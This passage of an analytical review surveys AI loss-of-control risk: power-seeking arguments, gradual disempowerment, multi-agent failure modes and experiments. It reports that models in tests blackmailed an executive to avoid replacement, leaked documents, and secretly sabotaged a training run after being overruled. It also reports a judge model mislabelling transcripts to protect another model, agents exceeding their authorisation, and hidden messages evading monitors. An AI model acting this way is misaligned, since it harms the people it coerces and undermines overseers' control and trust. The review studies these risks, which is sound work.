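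To apply the result to advanced trained agents, they add two premises, which they label as speculation. The first is that a highly trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and the second is that different rewards would produce different internal goals. They also note that reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will later aim for reward. The theorems thus give a reason to test trained agents for resistance to shutdown, but not a probability that any given agent will resist.

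### How much power an agent would pursue

An agent can value power without doing whatever it takes to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claims that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue some power, and that many agents may pursue so much that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim supports the argument for catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

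The usual reply is that AI agents may lack such competing values, because developers cannot specify everything they care about. Thorstad discusses an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts that such misalignment occurs, but objects that these systems were very simple, and that slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea a little too much, falls far short of indifference to human disempowerment.

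He also argues that language models understand instructions much better than those systems did. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

That answer is good evidence of moral understanding but weak evidence of how an agent would act. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), notes that an agent might understand why an action is wrong without being moved by that reason. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, a system can behave well in training while learning the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did, so the early trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on could miss the fault. Second, a model that learned only by imitating people might pick up ordinary human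 self-preservation, which would be more dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. Controlled experiments can test how far a model's actions reflect the moral understanding in its answers.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He assumes an agent with randomly drawn goals that maximises expected utility, meaning it chooses the option with the best average result by the standard of those goals. Power is a convergent goal under these assumptions, but knowing this often does little to predict what the agent will do, because no ranking of options by power holds for every goal. For example, a laboratory gives more power to an agent that wants to develop a drug, while a bank account gives more to one that wants to buy land.

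Tarsney argues that the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would be well placed to achieve its goal, whatever that was. The thesis is therefore a poor guide to an agent that can only edit spreadsheets, but a better one to a highly capable agent with access to much of the world's infrastructure. Tarsney does not claim that such agents will be misaligned, and he thinks it is still unclear how hard alignment will be.

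Thorstad's objection succeeds against the claim that instrumental convergence alone makes catastrophe likely, but it does not show that catastrophe is unlikely. The remaining disagreement is about what values training produces and whether developers can detect bad ones before giving an agent broad access. Neither the theorems nor the analogies with humans can resolve it.

### Losing control without any agent seeking power

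In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a passive route to loss of control that does not depend on instrumental convergence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and cooperation and so cannot neglect people entirely. If AI replaces that work, the need disappears, and deliberate steering weakens too.

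Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want largely because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI systems did most of the work, the income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push companies to give that work to AI.

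States could change in a similar way. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and security would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that rely on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

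Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, would shift the burden onto politics. People would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Problems in one system could therefore spread to the others instead of being corrected by them.

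Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces or the government does. In the absolute case, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Many people who hold the replacement doctrine expect humans to remain part of an automated economy as owners and consumers. Even if they did for a time, Kulveit and colleagues could still argue that people were losing control.

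The objection that AI will be deployed slowly is weaker against this argument than against predictions of a sudden takeover, because this argument already assumes gradual change. More time helps only if people use it to protect their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual account leaves out this response. In his view, it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and depicts a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers could organise, voters could demand limits, and governments could reverse course. People would also react to what they expected AI to do, perhaps long before it happened.

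Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that resistance would have to succeed in several systems at once, while companies and states that held back would lose ground to those that did not. This explains why resistance could fail, but does not establish that it would. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it does not show that people would keep control, and he expects that the response to AI could itself bring major social conflict.

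The argument depends on three empirical premises: that AI can replace nearly all human work, that institutions serve people less well when they no longer need them, and that political resistance comes too late or fails. A lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers would support the first premise but would provide little evidence about the other two, which concern how governments and voters respond.

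## The theoretical case that communication between agents adds to the risk

AI developers usually test agents one at a time, but a group can be unsafe even if every agent passes. Messages between agents can spread a bad instruction or let agents combine knowledge that their developers kept apart. Similar agents may also share a weakness without communicating. Restricting communication therefore removes only part of the risk of using many agents, and it stops agents from correcting one another.

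### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures as miscoordination, conflict or collusion, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to move right for an ambulance approaching from behind, following US driving rules, and another to move left, following Indian rules. In simulations, the two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the special training did so in 2 of 40. Each model had learned a workable rule, so testing either one alone might have revealed no problem. These were versions of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, but better models could make the same mistake if they had no time to agree on a rule. SIPRI describes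 a more dangerous scenario in which agents running a laboratory fail to coordinate on biosafety standards and accidentally release a pathogen.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. That would help its user, but if every assistant did it, restaurants would turn people away and then have empty tables. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can make results worse for the group. A lead agent could divide up a shared resource, such as a computing cluster, but groups of agents that form on their own may not have a leader.

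Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use programs that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2020), who found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. The programs could do this without sending each other messages, because each could respond to the other's prices.

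### What makes these failures more likely

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which can contribute to failures whether or not the agents share a goal.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A buyer's agent turns down a good used car because it cannot tell whether the seller's agent is honest |
| Network effects | A small error, or a change in which agents contact each other, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
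| Selection pressures | Companies keep the agents that beat their rivals, and these are the more aggressive or deceptive ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another until prices or attacks run out of control |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while those that can may also make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
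| Multi-agent security | An attacker who takes over one agent reaches others through it |

Network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency are most directly relevant to loss of control, because they can make a group of agents behave very differently from what tests of the individual agents would predict.

### How a bad instruction spreads

Agents often act on text they receive from other agents, so a mistaken or malicious instruction can travel through a group. Suppose each affected agent passes the instruction to R others on average. If it starts with one agent, the next round adds R agents, the round after that adds R², and so on. When R is below 1, the total is

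1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is 0.8, the instruction reaches about five agents in all, including the first. If R is 1.5, each round is larger than the last, and the tenth adds about 58 agents, bringing the total to about 171.

R depends on both how careful an agent is and how many others it messages. Suppose tests show that an agent rejects 85% of bad instructions. If each agent messages five others, R is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the instruction dies out after reaching about four agents. If each messages ten others, R is 1.5, and the instruction can keep spreading. The same agent can therefore be safe in one group and unsafe in another.

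The formula assumes that plenty of unaffected agents always remain. In a real group, spread slows once most contacts have already received the instruction. Averages also hide large differences between agents, since an orchestrator that directs hundreds of others can spread an error much further than a subagent that reports only to it. The message may also change as it spreads. When Hammond and colleagues had a model rewrite news articles repeatedly, its accuracy on factual questions fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

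*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a study in which a group of agents made substantially different decisions when the order of their interactions changed, even though the models and prompts stayed the same.

### How agents' reactions can run out of control

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other. Simple rules can produce this. Suppose one seller's program always charges 1% less than its rival, to attract customers, and the other always charges 30% more, because its seller has better reviews. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287, so a $100 book passes $24 million in 50 rounds. With a markup of 1%, the price would not rise. Either program would look reasonable in a test against a fixed price.

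Feedback was much faster in the 2010 flash crash, although Hammond and colleagues note that later studies did not blame the trading programs for starting it. SIPRI fears a similar spiral between two countries' cyber agents, if the attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks succeed and the defending agent learns that striking back is the best protection.

Stock exchanges can use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. This works because one organisation runs the exchange and can stop all trading at once. Agents that interact across the open internet have no single operator that can stop them all.

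Some mathematical studies of simple learning agents find that chaotic behaviour, which is practically impossible to predict, becomes typical as the number of agents grows. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of this among the most advanced AI systems, so chaos is a weaker reason for concern than ordinary feedback.

### What a group can do that its members cannot

Limits on what each agent can see give less protection if the agents can share what they know. For example, one hospital agent might have access to patients' names and ID numbers, and another to ID numbers and diagnoses. Neither agent alone can tell who has which illness, but they can work it out by combining their records. Messages are most useful when agents have different information, which is also when sharing can defeat these limits.

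Sharing also multiplies the effect of a single discovery. Suppose each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way around a restriction. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%, whether or not they communicate. Without communication, an average of one agent will know the method. If any agent that finds it tells all the others, the number who know it rises to an average of 63.

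Division of labour can give a group of agents new abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that can write a financial report none of its agents could write alone. A group could also complete a harmful task in steps that each look harmless. Testing one agent for dangerous abilities therefore does not show the limit of what the group can do.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of more specialised agents, and that people might not recognise it immediately. Single models have become much more capable since they wrote this, which makes the scenario less likely. But general-purpose agents can also divide up work, so the problem with testing agents one at a time remains.

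A group of agents can continue its work after any one of them has stopped. An agent might run for only an hour but leave notes in a shared file, which the next agent uses to carry on. Agents may also communicate through channels the developer did not plan. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. A short run gives an agent little reason to seek power, but a series of short runs that pass on the same plan could act more like one long run, and switching off one agent might not stop the others from carrying out the plan.

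In emergent agency, a group may have a goal. A termite colony builds a mound, for example, although it may make little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building one. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views in a consistent direction, although each program only tries to increase engagement or filter unwanted posts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when a group counts as a single agent, and warns that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals of its own.

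Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of this risk factor "quite speculative", and it is the only one for which they had no case study. There is better evidence for weaker group effects. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites work showing that populations of language-model agents can develop shared conventions and biases without central direction. But agents can settle on a common word without trying to achieve anything by it, so a convention need not involve a group goal. Pooled knowledge and division of labour are stronger reasons for concern because they do not require the group to have a goal of its own.

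### How responsibility gets lost

Agents in a group may each leave safety to the others. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical guidelines. One task was to raise a bank's profits, which discriminatory lending could achieve. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single agents using the same model, but followed the developer's guidelines less closely.

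The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, manager agents split up the work, and ethical constraints they did not write into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents preparing financial projections did not consider ethics, while a single agent could see the whole problem. Second, warnings had little effect. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but other agents ignored the concerns and later left those who had raised them off emails. In a software task, one agent proposed a news recommendation strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility among people, where each person assumes that someone else will act.

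The problem depends on the model and the task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams on an ethics scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to less than 0.05 in the consulting tasks. It also almost disappeared in a hospital task, but remained at 0.14 in the news recommendation task. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly showed no gap. An agent that behaves safely alone may therefore not do so in a team, but better models can reduce the difference.

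Responsibility for harm can also become hard to assign. If agents from five companies jointly cause harm, each company may reasonably say that it neither intended nor expected the result. Hammond and colleagues warn that legal liability may be unclear, which would weaken companies' incentive to prevent such harm.

### Why five checkers can miss the same fault

Using several agents to check the same work is a much weaker safeguard if they share blind spots. If five checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, all five miss the same fault once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss about 5% of faults, which is 5,000 times as many.

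| Number of checkers | Faults all miss if independent | Faults all miss if half of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A second checker still catches almost half of the faults that the first misses, but further checkers add almost nothing.

This is correlated failure, and real models show it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is approximately

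n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and each model was wrong on roughly a third of them, so the figures may be different for checks on an agent's actions.

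Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

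More capable models make fewer errors, however, which can outweigh the higher correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates the two effects. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each checker misses 10% of faults (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.36, both miss 4.2% of faults. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving each checker's miss rate reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation by the same amount on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another measure, it rose slightly. These results come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from written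 answers. They suggest choosing checkers mainly for accuracy.

Checkers can share a blind spot without communicating, so keeping them apart cannot remove it. But communication can add to the risk of error if checkers read one another's verdicts before reaching their own, because they can then adopt another checker's mistake.

### How communication can make agents safer

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness. Communication can help in some of their own examples. The two driving models blocked the ambulance because they had not agreed which way to move. If one could announce its move in time, the other could follow, and neither would benefit from misleading the other because both have the goal of clearing the road. Communication is a good remedy for miscoordination, but agents with opposing goals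 may use it to mislead each other.

Agents can also check one another. As the table shows, a checker is useful even if it shares half of another's blind spots. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that label online products, reports that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, so whether a panel helps depends on the judges and the task. Tomašev and colleagues argue that several layers of defence can work well if their failures are largely uncorrelated. For example, a program that enforces spending limits is likely to fail in different cases from a language model that reviews payments. A check also has to be able to stop the action, which the concerned agents in Shen and colleagues' teams could not do.

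The checker and the agent it checks might collude, which would defeat the purpose of the check. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can avoid this fairly easily, for instance by giving the two agents different objectives and training data and restricting communication between them. Hammond and colleagues, who cite his argument, reply that few researchers have tested how well such schemes resist collusion.

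Specialised agents can have narrower permissions than one agent that does everything. A company could let one agent read emails from outsiders and another make payments, so that a malicious email reaches only the agent that cannot spend money. This works if the payment agent accepts only limited requests, such as paying an approved supplier the amount on a matching invoice. If it carries out any request from the email agent, the pair is no safer than a single agent with both permissions.

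Messages also leave a record that people can read. Tamper-evident logs and a permanent identifier for each agent could help investigators trace a harmful action to its source. But a record is less useful for preventing harm if nobody can read it in time. At the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, monitoring would have to rely mainly on other AI systems, which may share the agents' blind spots. Language models can also hide information in ordinary-looking text, so someone reading the messages may miss some of what two agents told each other.

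Which agents can message each other affects most of these benefits. A group of ten agents has 45 channels to monitor if they can all message one another, but only nine if every other agent can communicate only with a lead agent. A bad instruction from one subagent must then pass through the lead agent to reach the others, so people can put their best filter there. But a lead agent that adopts the instruction can send it to all nine subagents at once, so this layout is safer only if the lead agent is harder to mislead than the others or is supervised more closely.

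## What controlled experiments show

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and keep everything else the same, so they can tell whether it causes an effect. They could test whether autonomy makes agents more dangerous by comparing the same agent on the same task with more and less freedom. To test communication, they could compare agents that can exchange messages with identical agents that cannot. Few experiments make exactly these comparisons. Most single-agent experiments vary the agent's goal or instructions, and many group experiments measure ordinary mistakes.

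### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the agent that day. The researchers recorded how often the agent used the affair to blackmail him. In a second scenario, they recorded how often it leaked confidential documents to a company that claimed to share the agent's goal.

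The researchers varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with a goal in the agent's instructions, such as serving American interests. The table shows results for five of the models, and each figure is based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
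| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in one run out of 100. The agents still had private information and could send emails freely, so autonomy without a motive was not enough to produce the behaviour in this setting.

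The model's goal also affected how often it leaked information. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's plans, and its leak rate ranged from 2%, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%. Explicit rules against the harmful actions reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%. A rule in the prompt is therefore much weaker than a technical limit, such as blocking emails to outsiders.

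The experiment's main weakness as evidence about autonomy is that every version gave the agent the same freedom. A person who had to approve each email could have stopped the threat before it reached the executive, but the experiment cannot show whether the agent would still have written the threat if its emails needed approval.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics say contrived scenarios and leading prompts produced the behaviour, and Anthropic's own account supports part of this criticism. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They closed off alternatives, for example by implying that employees had failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time. They also put the important facts close together, which may have led models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use.

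*Teaching Claude Why*, later work at the company by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), is consistent with this. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. Its safety training at the time was mostly ordinary chats, with no examples of tool use, so it had learned little about how to behave as an agent. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

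Defenders reply that the tests are meant to show what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in normal use. The control runs support this reply, because the behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed the motive. It also appeared in models from other developers, although the researchers had tuned the prompts only on Claude models. An agent that sends a threat because it is continuing a story is still blackmailing the person who receives it.

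The critics are right that a 96% rate in such a test does not estimate real-world frequency. If one agent in 100,000 ever faced a similar situation, a 96% rate would mean about one case of blackmail per 100,000 agents. Anthropic knew of no real cases when it published the study. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described a real coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. This was less serious than the simulated blackmail, but it shows that agents can put pressure on people outside a laboratory. Live trials such as *Agents of Chaos* are more realistic but give researchers less control over the conditions.

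### Newer models and newer scenarios

heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, which earlier Claude models failed.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of achieving this. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, which reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

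Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its score without correcting the underlying behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A perfect score on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere.

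Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to a planned training run on ethical grounds, and the project's leaders overruled it. Another AI model played the people and simulated the agent's surroundings. Unlike the original blackmail scenario, this one gave the agent the obvious alternative of openly refusing to help.

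Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials and concealed this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never hid their interference in 200 trials, but all of them sometimes interfered openly without permission. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 trials. These agents were acting on a moral objection, not trying to survive or gain resources, so the result supports concern about misalignment more than it supports the argument from instrumental convergence.

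The samples are too small to rank the models. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario mainly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have elicited interference from other models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called evaluations and 55.1% of those it called real deployments.

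This doesn't prove that the stated belief caused the difference, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its action. Asking the question also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. Even if Claude had blackmailed the executive in every run where it gave no answer, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the question.

Changing the model's internal activity provides stronger evidence. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents being in a test. Recognising the test had therefore hidden some misbehaviour. But the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 79%, so most of the improvement between the two models was probably real, unless the suppression left much of the model's test awareness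 in place.

Test awareness could also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as fiction in which nobody gets hurt. In 12 of its 20 runs of the training-run scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that recognising a test made the model more careful. Developers who use such propensity tests to help decide whether to release a model therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

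### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Agents can also exceed their users' authorisation in much less dramatic ways. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents carrying out tasks for a user went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for a version of GLM 5.3.

How often agents overstepped depended more on the model than on the scaffolding around it. Average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models, but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across types of scaffolding. Letting agents reason for longer did not consistently lower the rate, and none of 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, which suggests that they were not more careful when more was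 at stake.

The overall rate of one fifth depends on which tasks the researchers chose, so it can't be taken as the rate for everyday jobs. The failures are also closer to the deleted database than to a takeover. But they are evidence that agents can exceed their authority even without an elaborate blackmail scenario.

### Errors in teams of agents

The study of team designs by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing communication than the single-agent experiments do. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with tools and computing budget held equal, and measured how errors spread as well as overall performance.

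| Design | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent team | Nobody | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Central coordination | Each agent with a lead agent | 4.4 | 53.7% |
| Decentralised team | All agents with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | Each agent with a lead agent, and some with one another | 5.1 | 54.8% |

The amplification figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how much more often a team failed. Independent teams had an amplification figure of 17.2 but failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent (63.0% of tasks versus 53.4%). Error amplification did not significantly predict a team's performance once the researchers accounted for the team's other characteristics.

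The teams that did not communicate failed most often, while the others failed about as often as a single agent. Communication prevented some errors but introduced others. With a lead agent, agents overlooked information from earlier in the task at a rate of 8.3%, down from a baseline of between 15.8% and 25.2%. But coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% under central coordination and 12.4% in the hybrid design, compared with none in independent teams, which did not coordinate.

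The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of communication from those of checking. A lead agent reviewed its subagents' work, whereas the independent design joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. A simple vote might have caught some of the same errors without any messages between agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also criticises the study for not separating the effects of task size from those of team design. The study measured task success, so it provides little evidence about whether communication would help agents evade control.

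Later studies disagree about larger groups. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), performance kept improving up to 128 agents when they shared findings through a common message store. A group of seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an additional faulty agent, but the faulty agent only produced error messages and posted nothing to the store. An agent that posted convincing but false findings would be a harder test.

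*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that larger models in groups reach almost complete agreement and correct very few errors, while smaller models remain more independent. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that larger teams did not become more consistent from one run to the next, even where their average accuracy improved. Good average accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a team will behave predictably on a particular task.

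### What repeated rewriting does to information

The rewriting test by Hammond and colleagues isolates the loss of accuracy when information passes along a chain. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and answered the questions from the latest version. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, equivalent to losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time.

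Since the questions stayed the same, the rewriting must have caused the decline. But the style instructions gave the model reason to change the content, because a humorous version of an article may reasonably leave out names and dates. A comparison with a chain that had to preserve every fact would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

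Newer studies find similar problems under other conditions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that text became more distorted as chains of translations grew longer or included more languages or models. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing made medical claims sound increasingly certain, and that less random output did not prevent models from changing how certain a claim sounded. In a team of agents, a note that a file may be safe to delete could become a statement that it is safe. A developer could avoid this by giving the last agent the original note as well as the reworded version.

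### Cooperation and collusion

Models differ in how readily they cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents repeatedly chose between their own interests and the group's. Later generations could inherit successful strategies from earlier ones. Claude groups cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. These models are now old, and the experiment compared models without varying the agents' ability to communicate.

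Cooperation between AI systems is a danger when one is supposed to check the other. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. Each judge had to label whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "no". The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how they would use the label.

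As a judge of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse, and in 16.7% when told that the wrong label would do so. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence caused the difference. The judges' written reasoning often included both recognition of the refusal and an explicit decision to give the wrong label to protect it.

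These judges could have declined to answer, and some did. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges used it in most cases, but wrong labels still ranged from 4.4% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even without that option, a stricter definition of following instructions reduced Claude Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%.

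This result is relevant to Drexler's argument that developers can prevent collusion by restricting communication, because the judge protected the other model's behaviour without any chance to make a deal. It did so because the two models shared the same values. Judges from other developers had lower error rates in this experiment, at 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the researchers chose refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend, and other companies' models might protect different behaviour.

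### Separating autonomy from communication

Competition can also lead agents to exceed their authority. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) placed two agents in simulated settings, such as a system for testing and releasing software, and tested whether they took actions that their permissions allowed but their assignments did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstepped in all 52 runs when the agents competed for rewards and the researchers listed the relevant action, but there were no violations in 52 runs when the agents' rewards were independent.

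Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although zero violations in 52 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. When the researchers did not list the action, they recorded no violations, even under competition. The results for other models are less certain. GLM-5, for instance, gave no answer in about a third of the runs where the action was unlisted, so some of its zero-violation results don't reflect a decision to behave well.

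This experiment comes closest of these to testing autonomy, because the researchers varied which actions they offered the agent. They did not vary communication, how long the agent ran, or whether a person had to approve its actions, so the experiment shows that competition can cause failures among agents that already have considerable freedom. Shen and colleagues' comparison of single agents and teams has a similar limit. Their teams divided up the work as well as exchanging messages, and either could have weakened the agents' attention to ethics.

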